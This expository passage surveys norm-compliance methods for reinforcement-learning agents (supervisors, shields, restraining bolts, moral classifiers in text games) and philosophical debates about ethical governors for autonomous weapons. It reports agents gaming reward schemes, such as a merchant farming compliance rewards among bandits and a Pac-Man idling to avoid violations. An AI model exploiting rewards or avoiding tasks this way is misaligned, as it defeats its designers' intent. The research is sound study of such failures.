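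The results were less extreme in the larger maze, perhaps because there was usually another route. Neufeld concludes that training on the norm worked better there than the supervisor alone, and suggests that the trained agent had learned to avoid getting trapped. But the difference, 34 ghosts against 43, is small enough to be chance. There is stronger evidence that combining the two worked better than the supervisor alone, with 21 ghosts against 43.

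Giving the norm strict priority failed in the larger maze. That version of Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could not break any prohibition, because no norm required it to play.

Neufeld also changed the norms to permit eating the blue ghost. The supervised agent used this permission without retraining, and ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The agent trained on the norm could not learn the new rule. An agent can learn a norm only if its inputs distinguish the categories the norm mentions, and this agent's description of the maze gave the number of ghosts nearby but not their colour. After Neufeld rewrote the description to separate the colours, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

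### When norms conflict or an agent has already broken one

Defeasible logic resolves conflicts between norms by ranking them. Neufeld's example is a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child. The duty to save the child outranks the speed limit, so the prover treats speeding as compliant and the agent receives no penalty. Waiving the penalty seems right when the conflict is nobody's fault. But a robot that promised to be in two rooms at ten o'clock would also escape a penalty for the promise it broke, so it would have no incentive to stop making such promises. Neufeld leaves open how a program could tell the two cases apart.

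Duties that arise only after another has been broken are harder still. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. For the household robot, one might be "give the dose before ten, but if you have missed it, call the doctor". Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that the temporal logic used for shields loses the second duty. If *a* is the main duty and *b* the fallback, then

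$$
G\,a\ \wedge\ G(\neg a\rightarrow b)\ \equiv\ G\,a
$$

An agent that always does *a* satisfies the fallback automatically, so the fallback adds nothing to the specification. If the agent fails to do *a* even once, it permanently violates the specification and the automaton enters its error state. A shield built from that automaton then does not favor calling the doctor over doing nothing.

Neufeld's trained agent has the same difficulty for a different reason. It can take only one action at a time, so when it is obliged to do *a*, the prover derives that every other action is forbidden. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for taking the fallback as for ignoring both duties. Neufeld proposes penalties that grow with the number of norms broken, much like the supervisor's count of lesser evils, but did not show that an agent could learn from them.

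*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) replaces the theorem prover with weak constraints, which a solver may violate for a penalty, so the supervisor can compare violations by their penalties. The study tested this supervisor on vegan and vegetarian Pac-Man over 1,000 games.

### Restraining bolts

In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, a mechanism that adds rewards without blocking any actions. It is named after the device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*. Designers write each requirement as a temporal formula, and an automaton tracks the agent's behaviour and adds a reward at every step where the formula is satisfied. The agent's state includes the automaton's state during learning, so the agent can take account of what has already happened.

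Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show that rewarding compliance can backfire with conditional norms. Their agent is a merchant that collects wood and ore and carries them to market. The norm is "if you are at a tree, do not take wood". The agent satisfies this norm at every step it spends away from a tree, so the restraining bolt rewards it for wasting time.

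In a small example, he earns 50 points for each item he collects and 100 for each he delivers, and future rewards lose 10 per cent of their value per step. For leaving the wood alone to pay better than taking it, the bolt's reward *r* must satisfy

$$
r>50+100\times0.9^{6}\approx103.1
$$

But if *r* is above about 60, the merchant does better by staying among the bandits, collecting the reward while he repeatedly fails to escape. No value of *r* makes him both obey the norm and finish his journey.

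Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the scheme. Their normative restraining bolt penalises violations and does not reward compliance. The automaton resets after a violation, so the agent still has an incentive to comply next time. An exception adds back exactly what the penalty removes. When they deducted 100 points from the merchant for taking wood but returned them if he had no wood yet, he took wood once and then stopped.

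Separate penalties also preserve contrary-to-duty obligations. A "pacifist" merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 if he is attacked there and does not hand over his goods. Neufeld and colleagues forced him through one such area. He gave up his goods there and avoided the next dangerous area when he had a choice. Without the reset, he would have entered it, because he would have kept losing the same points for the first violation whatever he did. In a third test, with a 50-point penalty for not reaching the market by sunset, he took a shorter and less profitable route.

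These tests show one learned route for each set of norms, after 5,000 training episodes, and give no violation rates. The team chose the penalties by trial and error. The merchant weighs each penalty against what it can earn, so it would break a norm if doing so earned enough. A shield never allows a violation in exchange for higher earnings, but it gives no guidance once a violation has happened.

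### How far the results extend

Most of these worlds are small. Pac-Man's larger maze has a few hundred squares, and the merchant cannot turn back. The bigger worlds, such as Seaquest, still have simple rules, and the simulator supplies every fact the check needs. Neufeld and colleagues say that Pac-Man offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms.

Computation is another limit. Neufeld and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that running a theorem prover throughout training takes a lot of computation and does not account for norms with deadlines. Restraining bolts avoid this computation because a program can store each automaton as a table. But the merchant also learns a separate value for every state and action, and a table of these values becomes enormous in a complex world. Neufeld and colleagues planned to replace this table with a neural network and to test the method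 in driving simulators.

More recent experiments use similar tasks. The 2025 shields that repair their own specifications ran on Seaquest and a mine-pump controller. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) continues the work on written norms with an end-to-end pipeline for norm-compliant learners.

Larger worlds also make it harder to describe the situation to the agent. In the maze, Neufeld had to add one feature for each ghost's colour. She warns that people who know both the environment and the norms must choose such features by hand, which could be infeasible in more complex cases.

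## Philosophical arguments about hand-coded moral checks

Neufeld got her Pac-Man agent to spare most orange ghosts by adding colour to its inputs. This worked because nobody disputes which ghosts are orange. Several philosophers argue that norms about people are different, and that no programmer could write them all down. Others argue that a machine could follow every norm and still be unfit to decide. Most of these philosophers had autonomous weapons in mind, but their premises apply to action checks in general, and some apply equally to a trained classifier.

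### Whether moral judgement can be codified

In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that no weapon could exercise moral judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reconstructs their argument like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
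2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has a long history. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further with moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not rest on general principles at all, because whether a fact counts for or against an act depends on the rest of the situation. If the woman in the kitchen asks the household robot for her tablets, her request is normally a reason to bring them. If she has already asked three times in an hour, the same request suggests that she is confused and becomes a reason to hold them back. A programmer can add a clause for this, but the particularist expects the new clause to fail in some other case.

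The argument depends on two meanings of "codifiable". In the first sense, moral judgement is codifiable if someone could state its principles in a list that people can use. McDowell and Dancy may well be right that it is not, but a machine doesn't need such a list. A program can infer its own standards from a large set of sample cases, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out. In the second sense, moral judgement is codifiable if some program, however long and unreadable, could reproduce the judgements. The first premise is then true of any computer, but the second becomes a much bolder claim. Purves and colleagues support it with the work of Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer's discrete instructions could never replicate the tacit knowledge in human decisions. That support now looks weaker, because programs that recognise faces have since learned much that nobody could write down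 as rules.

A moral classifier therefore avoids most of the argument. But if the most extreme particularism were true, there would be no pattern in how facts bear on moral verdicts, and past cases would be no guide to new ones. Children could not then learn morality from examples either, which is a reason to doubt the extreme version. If a more moderate version is true, a classifier could judge ordinary cases well but go wrong when one unusual fact reverses the verdict.

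Hand-coded checks need a different defence, namely that they can work without a complete morality. In *A case for “killer robots”*, Arandjelović reports a reply by Burri that a weapon needs only conditions that are sufficient for a permissible attack, within limits that a commander sets. A naval gun that may fire only at missiles flying towards its ship does not need a theory of justice.

But McDowell's warning applies to sufficient conditions too, because something other than a missile may fly towards the ship. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin blames this partly on people under stress fitting new information to what they already expect, and argues that robots need not share this weakness. He may be right, but a robot with a badly drawn rule would have made the same mistake without any stress.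 Arkin also says that translating the laws of war into a "bounded morality" that a machine can use is an unsolved problem, so the bounded mission is still a research plan.

### The right act without the right reason

Purves and colleagues have a second argument, which would hold even if a machine always chose lawful targets:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
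3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide, even when it decides correctly.

To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues describe a sociopathic soldier who fights by the rules but cannot be moved by moral reasons. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting thousands like him. Purves and colleagues think other considerations could outweigh this objection, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, so they do not call for an absolute ban.

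Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates that comparison with invented numbers. In its example, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no grasp of moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier makes 200 wrongful attacks and the machine makes 50, and it is hard to justify the additional 150 to their victims by saying that the soldier meant well. But the example assumes that the machine is better at recognising targets, which Arkin's simulations did not test.

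Arkin bases his whole case on a comparison with humans. He expects a robot to behave better than soldiers do, not perfectly, and he cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property without need. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. The survey shows that Arkin's standard is low, but not that any robot meets it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) similarly argues that the critics compare machines with an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally.

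*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, treats the sociopath's defect as an advantage in a weapon. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for the right reason cannot act for a wrong one either, which makes it morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act well. On this view, only an ideal army's reasons would make it preferable to such weapons.

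This is convincing about hatred and revenge, but the same incapacity rules out mercy. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, though 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have disputed the figure, and Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to train people to fight. If it is even partly right, human reluctance has spared many people whom the law allowed soldiers to kill. The governor has no equivalent, because it restrains a robot only where someone has coded a restraint.

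Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers who proposed the argument, later acknowledged with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

The objection also applies to a moral classifier, because training on human judgements does not give a program the attitudes the second premise requires. A weaker version requires only that the decision depend on the facts that make the act right or wrong. This requirement is arguably harder for classifiers to meet than for hand-coded checks. The governor blocks the attack on the funeral because the target is near a cemetery, and it reports this reason. A classifier's score may depend on the same fact or on a phrase that happened to accompany wrongdoing in its training examples.

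*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes a behavioural test for such differences. Experimenters increase what an agent must give up to help another agent and observe whether it keeps helping. They then repeat the test with a morally neutral task, since an agent that persists in both may simply be inflexible. The study ran only the first half of the test, on agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it drew no conclusion about their moral cognition.

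A robot under a strict governor would do well on a version of this test that measured restraint. It would not attack a cemetery for any military gain, though it would still choose the cheaper of two routes home. An agent under policy shaping, which deducts a fixed 10 points for a forbidden action, would take that action once it was worth more than 10 extra points. The test can therefore measure how firmly a check holds, but it cannot settle the dispute with Purves and colleagues, because the governor passes it without having any attitudes.

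### Agents that work from reasons

To meet the right-reasons objection, a group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence has proposed a shield that derives an agent's duties from morally relevant facts and learns from criticism which facts matter (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024, *Acting for the Right Reasons*).

Their example is a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. Two rules cover these situations:

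$$
\delta_1:\ B\rightarrow\text{wait},\qquad \delta_2:\ D\rightarrow\text{rescue},\qquad \delta_1<\delta_2
$$

*B* means that somebody is on the bridge, *D* means that somebody is drowning, and the last term ranks the duty to rescue above the duty to wait. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. A rule binds the robot if its fact holds, its duty is compatible with the other duties the robot has adopted, and no stronger applicable rule contradicts it. When both facts hold and the robot can fulfil both duties, both rules bind. When the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water, only the rescue rule binds. The shield then removes every action that is not a first step towards fulfilling the binding duties, so it can enforce obligations as well as prohibitions.

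The robot begins with no rules. Suppose it has learned the duties to wait and to rescue, but not their ranking, when it meets the blocked bridge. It picks one duty at random, say waiting, and the shield removes the move south, one of the robot's six actions. The person drowns. A "moral judge", who may be any human observer, tells the robot that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The robot adds the ranking and from then on puts rescue first whenever the two duties conflict.

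The robot has learned to push a bystander into the water to reach somebody else. Many people would say it should have waited, because they consider endangering a person worse than failing to save one. Baum and colleagues deliberately leave open which answer is right. They ask that the agent's own reasons support its actions, which they call internal justification. They distinguish this from external justification, where the reasons that really exist support the action. A robot with a bad teacher could act in ways that are internally but not externally justified.

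Two judges who disagree would cause a different problem. If a second judge told the robot that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge, the update would rank waiting above rescuing without removing the earlier ranking of rescuing above waiting. Each rule would defeat the other, and neither duty would bind. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research, and plan to start with an automatic judge that applies hand-written rules. A robot taught by that judge could at best learn those rules, so it would have the same gaps.

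Whether the design answers Purves and colleagues depends on what acting for a reason requires. It meets the weaker version of their objection, since the robot turns back from its delivery because of the drowning person and can give that as its reason. Neufeld's normative supervisor, whose rules are also explicit, meets it too. Baum and colleagues add a way to learn the rules and their ranking from reasons that people give. Their design does not give the robot attitudes, and the part that chooses among the remaining actions still learns only from the reward for delivering packages.

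The 2024 proposal contains no experiment. It assumes that the environment supplies the morally relevant facts and that the designers list in advance which actions begin a rescue. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the proposal into an architecture for agents that recognise such facts themselves and infer their obligations from a learned theory of reasons.

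### Matthias's objections to the governor

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) objects to the name of Arkin's "ethical governor". He begins by arguing that, unlike James Watt's governor, it can conflict with its owner's interests. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a steady speed, but an army wants to win, and impartial moral rules will sometimes favour the enemy. The people who build and operate the robot therefore have a motive to weaken the rules, and Matthias concludes that this makes effective control impossible.

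Armies already submit to courts martial and legal advisers, partly out of self-interest, so "impossible" is too strong. Arkin points to the damage that the My Lai massacre did to public opinion and morale. A conflict of interest is still a good argument for outside inspection, which Matthias demands. In the interview *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012), he asks who has ever read and approved the code. He wants independent third parties to design such modules and the public to be able to inspect them, and he notes that the enemy also has an interest in seeing the code. No army is likely to agree to show it to the enemy, who could exploit the rules by, for example, parking convoys beside cemeteries.

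Matthias also criticizes the idea that ethics consists of correcting deviations from a reference action, as Watt's device corrects deviations from a set speed. This criticism fits Arkin's guilt variable, which responds to unexpected damage, better than the governor itself, which vetoes an attack before it happens. His more serious point is that conscience sometimes rejects the reference action. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr about Germans who saved lives by refusing orders under the Third Reich, and soldiers who would not fire on fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. A governor can block an order that breaks its coded rules, but it has no way to reject the authority that wrote them.

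Matthias's third objection is that Arkin confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. He cites the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin reproduces. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, and another makes enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets. Matthias reads the second as covering civilian airliners and calls the rules contradictory. The governor would handle this conflict safely if it recognised the airliner, because any active prohibition overrides a permission or an obligation to attack. But the example shows that soldiers read such rules with a good deal of common sense that the text leaves out.

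Matthias warns that experiments with "moral" controllers could end up regulating the battlefield without public scrutiny. The philosopher Peter Asaro raises a related concern in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), saying that philosophers must consider whether others could use their work to justify some terrible new weapon.

Trained classifiers are even harder to scrutinize than the governor. An inspector with access to the code and weights could read the governor's prohibitions but would have to test a classifier case by case, because it consists of millions of numerical weights. The clash of interests also remains, because the company or army that runs the agent usually chooses the training examples and the threshold. A classifier could embody some dissent if outsiders supplied its examples and the operator could not retrain it or switch it off.

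### "Civilian" and "proportionate"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose best-known spokesman was the roboticist Noel Sharkey, has used an argument about particular words. As Philosophical Disquisitions quotes it, the campaign holds that robots would lack the judgement and understanding of context needed to tell soldiers from civilians and to assess proportionality. Human Rights Watch made a similar case in its report *Losing Humanity*. The reasoning behind the claim goes roughly as follows:

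1. To apply a norm, an agent has to decide whether terms such as "civilian" fit the case in front of it.
2. A rule for deciding this would contain further terms that have to be applied in turn.
3. So the application of any norm eventually depends on judgement that no rule supplies.
4. A hand-coded check has only rules.
5. So it cannot apply the norm by itself.

The law of war provides many examples for this argument. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces, and withdraws their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers still argue over whether a farmer who stores ammunition for a militia is taking a direct part. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm is "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, but the Protocol provides no scale for comparing the two. Schieman,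 in the philosophy journal *Existenz*, adds that following these laws requires dealing with meanings that change with context and with considerations that may come from any part of the situation.

Unlike the codifiability argument, this one would apply even if the list of norms were complete. It shows that somebody has to exercise judgement, but not that they must do so at the moment of firing. Arkin's damage table, for example, relies on judgement exercised in advance. *Robots and respect* likewise argues that the critics have not shown that machines are inherently unable to tell lawful from unlawful targets.

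Arkin's other reply is that a robot can hold its fire when in doubt, because it does not need to protect itself. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* makes the same argument and uses the average soldier as the standard the robot must beat. The law supports this reply, since under the Protocol a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. But the reply works only when the robot registers the doubt. A sensor may detect with 98 per cent confidence that a man is carrying a rifle, but that does not show whether he is a combatant or a shepherd guarding his flock. Holding fire also harms villagers when the robot's task is to protect them from the people it declines to shoot.

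A moral classifier changes the fourth premise. It learns from thousands of cases that people have labelled rather than from a definition of "proportionate", so it depends on their judgement, and someone must choose whose judgement to use. Suppose that ten people consider the attack on the convoy with the taxi parked next to it, and six call it proportionate. If the designers record the majority view, the classifier learns that the attack was acceptable, and the four dissenting judgements are lost. If they record the average, it learns a score of 0.6, and whoever sets the threshold decides the case. The result may also depend on whether the ten are air force lawyers or taxi drivers. A more accurate classifier would reproduce the chosen labels more faithfully, but its accuracy would not justify the choice of labels.

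### The cost of exact evaluation

Some critics argue that robots cannot evaluate the morality of their acts exactly in the limited time they have to decide. An exact evaluation would have to account for everything that could follow from an act, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The consequence engine illustrates how quickly computing time rises as a system looks further ahead. It took half a second to simulate 30 actions. If any of the same 30 could follow each action, looking two actions ahead would mean simulating 930 and would take 15.5 seconds. Looking three ahead would take nearly eight minutes, too long to keep anyone in the arena from falling into the hole.

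Faster computers postpone this difficulty, but there are problems that no computer can solve in general. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, use mathematical logic and theoretical computer science to look for such limits in thought experiments about autonomous weapons. In the classic example from the field, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop. If a robot had to choose between two switches, and the safe choice depended on whether an arbitrary program would stop, no method could guarantee the right choice.

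People could not guarantee it either, and nobody concludes that people should stop making moral decisions. The argument works against a machine that claims to find the best action, but much less well against one that only rules out certain bad actions. The governor checks a short list of constraints, and the hot-water shield covers only a few hundred states. Both avoid the explosion by leaving out most of morality, which again raises the worry about what happens outside the bounded mission.

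A moral classifier usually takes about as long on a hard case as on an easy one of the same length. This makes it practical, but it also means the classifier cannot run a long search when a case requires one. If whether an act is wrong depends on a chain of twenty consequences, the classifier has to score the act by its resemblance to earlier cases, and only testing can show whether that is good enough.

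### Who answers for an approved act

Robert Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, which Arkin's responsibility advisor was meant to answer, belongs to a wider argument about what Matthias named the responsibility gap:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. When a machine decides for itself, its behaviour may be such that neither its programmer nor its operator could have foreseen or prevented it.
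3. So for some harms, it is fair to hold nobody responsible.

In the interview with Reisener and Lehr, Matthias compared such harms to a house collapsing in an earthquake even though its builders followed every regulation. For financial damage, he suggested a legal fiction in which the machine itself carries insurance. He saw no similar solution for criminal guilt.

An action check makes it harder to assign responsibility because the decision now also depends on the people who built the check. Suppose a robot's recognition system misses some graves and the governor lets the robot shell the cemetery. The commander relied on the governor, the governor's programmers relied on the sensors, and the sensor engineers had warned that performance drops in fog. The commander can now defend himself by pointing to the governor's approval, which he could not have done before the check existed.

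Arkin responded by making people accept responsibility by name before the mission. This establishes who will be punished, but it does not give them the control that would make the punishment fair. Matthias doubts that having a human in the loop helps much either. He describes a robot that locates a gun by its muzzle flash and shoots back within a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to consider the decision.

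Schieman, in a preprint on responsibility for autonomous weapons, fears that a wrongful killing by a machine might leave a great many people to blame rather than no one, because war is a collective activity and the machine acts on their behalf. This fits the cemetery case better than Matthias's earthquake does, because each person involved could have acted differently.

Readable rules at least help divide the blame. If a governor failed to register that a target was near a cultural landmark, an investigator could see that this fact was missing from its blackboard and trace the fault to the sensors. With a moral classifier, the investigator may find only that the score was 0.48 and the threshold 0.5, with no single label or line of code that produced the score. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that with machine learning people remain responsible for the weapon's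 decisions without being able to control them.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that the case against rule-following robots neglects machine learning, and proposes that useful military robots should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. The moral judge of Baum and colleagues is a simple version of this, since its criticism changes the robot's later conduct. Matthias thinks machines have an advantage over convicts here, because reprogramming can guarantee that a specific fault never recurs. That is true of a coded rule, but not of a learned classifier. Retraining a classifier on a case it got wrong will probably correct that case, but it doesn't guarantee correct verdicts in similar cases, and it may change verdicts that were right before.

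## Game experiments: moral classifiers that steer agents

The early experiments on whether a moral classifier improves an agent's behaviour used text adventures, games in which the computer describes a scene in words and the player types commands such as "open the window". In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used 25 of these games to test what they called an artificial conscience, the first trained system to go by that name. They named the collection Jiminy Cricket, after the insect who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. Nahian and colleagues tried a related idea the same year, but their game worlds had only 12 locations, compared with 1,838 in Jiminy Cricket.

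### Twenty-five annotated games

Infocom published the games in the 1980s. Students spent six months reading the 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every passage where the player does something morally significant. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2, and lying or trespassing is a 1. A failed attempt scores one point lower than the act.

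An act is labelled bad if any aspect of it is bad, even if something else outweighs it, so a player who breaks into a house to save somebody has still trespassed. The games' scores are a poor guide to conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert walkthroughs and found that 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The agent in the experiments has two parts. A small language model, trained on transcripts of people playing other games, suggests commands for the current scene. A second network estimates the Q-value of each command and the agent then picks one at random, with higher probabilities for higher values:

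$$P(a_i)=\frac{e^{Q(a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(a_j)}}$$

Each agent trained for 15,000 steps, in episodes of up to 100 actions. Such agents soon get stuck, so Hendrycks and colleagues started them at five points along each walkthrough, giving 125 experiments per method.

### Threshold or soft score

The conscience is RoBERTa-large, a language model that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned on everyday scenarios from their ETHICS dataset of human moral judgements. It gives each suggested command a score for immorality. They tried two ways of turning this score into a deduction from the Q-value. One was policy shaping with a threshold, which deducts a flat 10 points from any command that scores above it. The other deducts points in proportion to the score:

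$$Q'(c,a)=Q(c,a)-10\cdot f(a)$$

The agent's probabilities depend exponentially on the Q-values, so deducting the full 10 points from a command's Q-value divides the odds of choosing it by about 22,000. This effectively bans the command as long as the classifier leaves some other command unflagged.

Suppose the agent is in a pantry with a butler and can choose from three commands. The Q-values and scores are invented, but the threshold of 0.39 is the one used in the experiments.

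| Command | Q-value | Immorality score | Q′ with threshold | Q′ with soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stab the butler | 4.0 | 0.90 | −6.0 | −5.0 |
| Take the lantern | 3.5 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Go north | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Without a conscience, the agent stabs the butler 57 per cent of the time. Both methods almost eliminate this, but they lead to different choices between the two harmless commands. With the threshold, the agent takes the lantern, the one with the higher Q-value, 82 per cent of the time. With the soft score, it takes the lantern only 27 per cent of the time and usually goes north. The lantern's score of 0.30 is noise, perhaps because "take" often appears in sentences about theft, but it lowers the command's value by 3 points, enough to rank it below going north.

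The threshold also has a drawback, because a harmful command that scores 0.38 goes unpenalised while a harmless one that scores 0.40 is effectively banned. In the experiments, agents with the threshold still did better, averaging 1.90 on the immorality measure, which counts only bad acts towards others, against 2.42 for agents with soft scores. They also earned more of the available points, 3.64 per cent against 3.08 per cent.

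Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold by having the language model suggest 100 commands at each step of the walkthroughs and choosing the value at which the classifier flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones. This required the games' moral labels, which they otherwise used only for evaluation. An engineer in a new environment would have no such labels and might choose a worse threshold.

A false-block rate of 10 per cent barely affected the agent's performance, because the language model suggests many commands. If the classifier blocks a harmless one, the agent can often use another.

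### Results with and without the oracle

| Player | Average immorality | Points earned (% of those available) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among suggested commands | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| Agent without a conscience | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Agent with the trained classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Agent with the oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Human expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 |

The oracle, which applied the games' own labels, reduced average immorality by 3.00. The trained classifier reduced it by 1.23, about 41 per cent as much. The average immorality of 0.13 that remained under the oracle comes from situations in which every command available to the agent was immoral.

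Hendrycks and colleagues write that their artificial conscience reduced immorality by 64 per cent, but the average immorality score fell from 3.13 to 1.90, a reduction of 39 per cent. They seem to have divided the reduction by the new average instead of the old one, which gives about 65 per cent. They also write that the agent behaved better in 23 of the 25 games, but their table shows 22. The agent behaved worse with the conscience in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*.

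Just over half of the improvement came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, in which the agent without a conscience had averaged 10.76 and 9.31. In the other 23, the average fell by about a quarter, from 2.53 to 1.88, which is a more realistic estimate of the classifier's effect in a typical game.

The random player did nearly as much harm as the trained agent without a conscience, so most of the immorality was probably clumsiness, such as hitting people to see what happens, rather than a strategy for earning points. A check can remove pointless harm with little loss of points, which helps explain why the agent earned almost as many with the conscience as without it.

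The walkthroughs suggest that this would change if the agents played better. The experts who wrote them took few unnecessary immoral actions but still accumulated 14.12 points of immorality while earning a full score. A conscience that effectively bans immoral actions could therefore keep a competent player from finishing the game. The agents of 2021 earned less than 4 per cent of the points and rarely got far enough to have to choose between avoiding immoral actions and making progress.

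### What the classifier could not see

The classifier's input "I burn the letter" did not show whether the letter was scrap paper or evidence of a murder. If the agent abandoned an injured man, the input was "I go north." The input also did not show whether an attempt would succeed, although the games' labels depend on that.

The classifier was mediocre even at judging self-contained scenarios. On a hard test set of commonsense moral questions, it was right 63.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. In the games, it scored a randomly chosen immoral command higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 72.5 per cent of the time.

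Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. It was worse overall, with an average immorality of 2.44, but better at preventing the gravest acts, such as killing. The total for these acts fell 26 per cent, from 0.054 to 0.040. (The paper gives 34 per cent, apparently because of the same error as before.) Classifiers can miss different kinds of wrongdoing, so a designer who compares only their averages may choose one that misses more of the gravest acts.

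Policy shaping probably did better than the reward penalty partly because the penalty was small. Once the agent has learned it, a penalty of 0.5 lowers a command's Q-value by roughly that amount, which reduces the odds of choosing the command by only about 39 per cent. Policy shaping divided the odds by 22,000. The experiment therefore compared a mild deterrent with a near-ban, so it is weak evidence about which placement would be better at equal strength.

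Policy shaping works from the first step of training, which even a heavier penalty would not do. Agents with policy shaping behaved less immorally than the unshaped agent at every stage of training.

### A conscience in the suggestions

All these results depend on the games' labels, so it matters whether other people would agree with those labels. Two annotators in the 2021 project independently labelled 42 scenes and always agreed on whether an act was good or bad and whom it affected. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 preceding turns of the game. The workers agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, and with the full label, including severity, 24 per cent of the time.

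The annotators had a shared rulebook and judged each act in isolation, while the workers saw what had led up to it. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the workers' judgements would contradict the oracle about a third of the time in these scenes. The oracle's near-perfect result therefore shows that policy shaping can enforce a given set of labels, but not whether those labels are right.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also built a different kind of conscience, which they called GALAD. It uses Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, which can take the scene into account as well as the command. With 11 billion parameters, Delphi was too slow to consult at every step, so they used it before the game began, while training the small language model that suggests commands. Each example in the training data is a command that a player once typed in some scene, and Delphi's verdict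 determines how much the small model learns from it:

$$L=\lambda\,\big(1-P(\text{bad}\mid c,a)\big)\,L_{\text{seq}}$$

*L*<sub>seq</sub> is the ordinary training loss for command *a* in scene *c*, and λ is a scaling factor. If Delphi gives a command a 90 per cent chance of being bad, the example gets a tenth of its normal weight. The resulting model seldom suggests such commands. GALAD doesn't check actions while the game is running, so if the model does suggest a harmful command, nothing stops the agent from choosing it.

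The table gives average harm and progress over 25 games. Harm here includes harm to the agent itself and is counted regardless of severity, so the figures are not comparable with the 2021 figures.

| Agent | Harm | Points earned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 2.35 | 3.48 |
| 2021 conscience | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| 2021 conscience, suggestions trained on more games | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 |
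| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 |
| GALAD with a reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45 |
| GALAD with the oracle | 0.45 | 3.52 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harm by 15 per cent compared with the 2021 conscience, and reduced harm per percentage point of progress by 25 per cent.

The third row combines the 2021 classifier with a language model that was trained on more games and generates a wider range of workable commands. The agent earned slightly more points, but harm rose by 46 per cent. An action check that misses a fixed share of violations lets more through when the agent proposes more violations, so engineers cannot assume that a check tested on a weak agent will protect as well on a stronger one.

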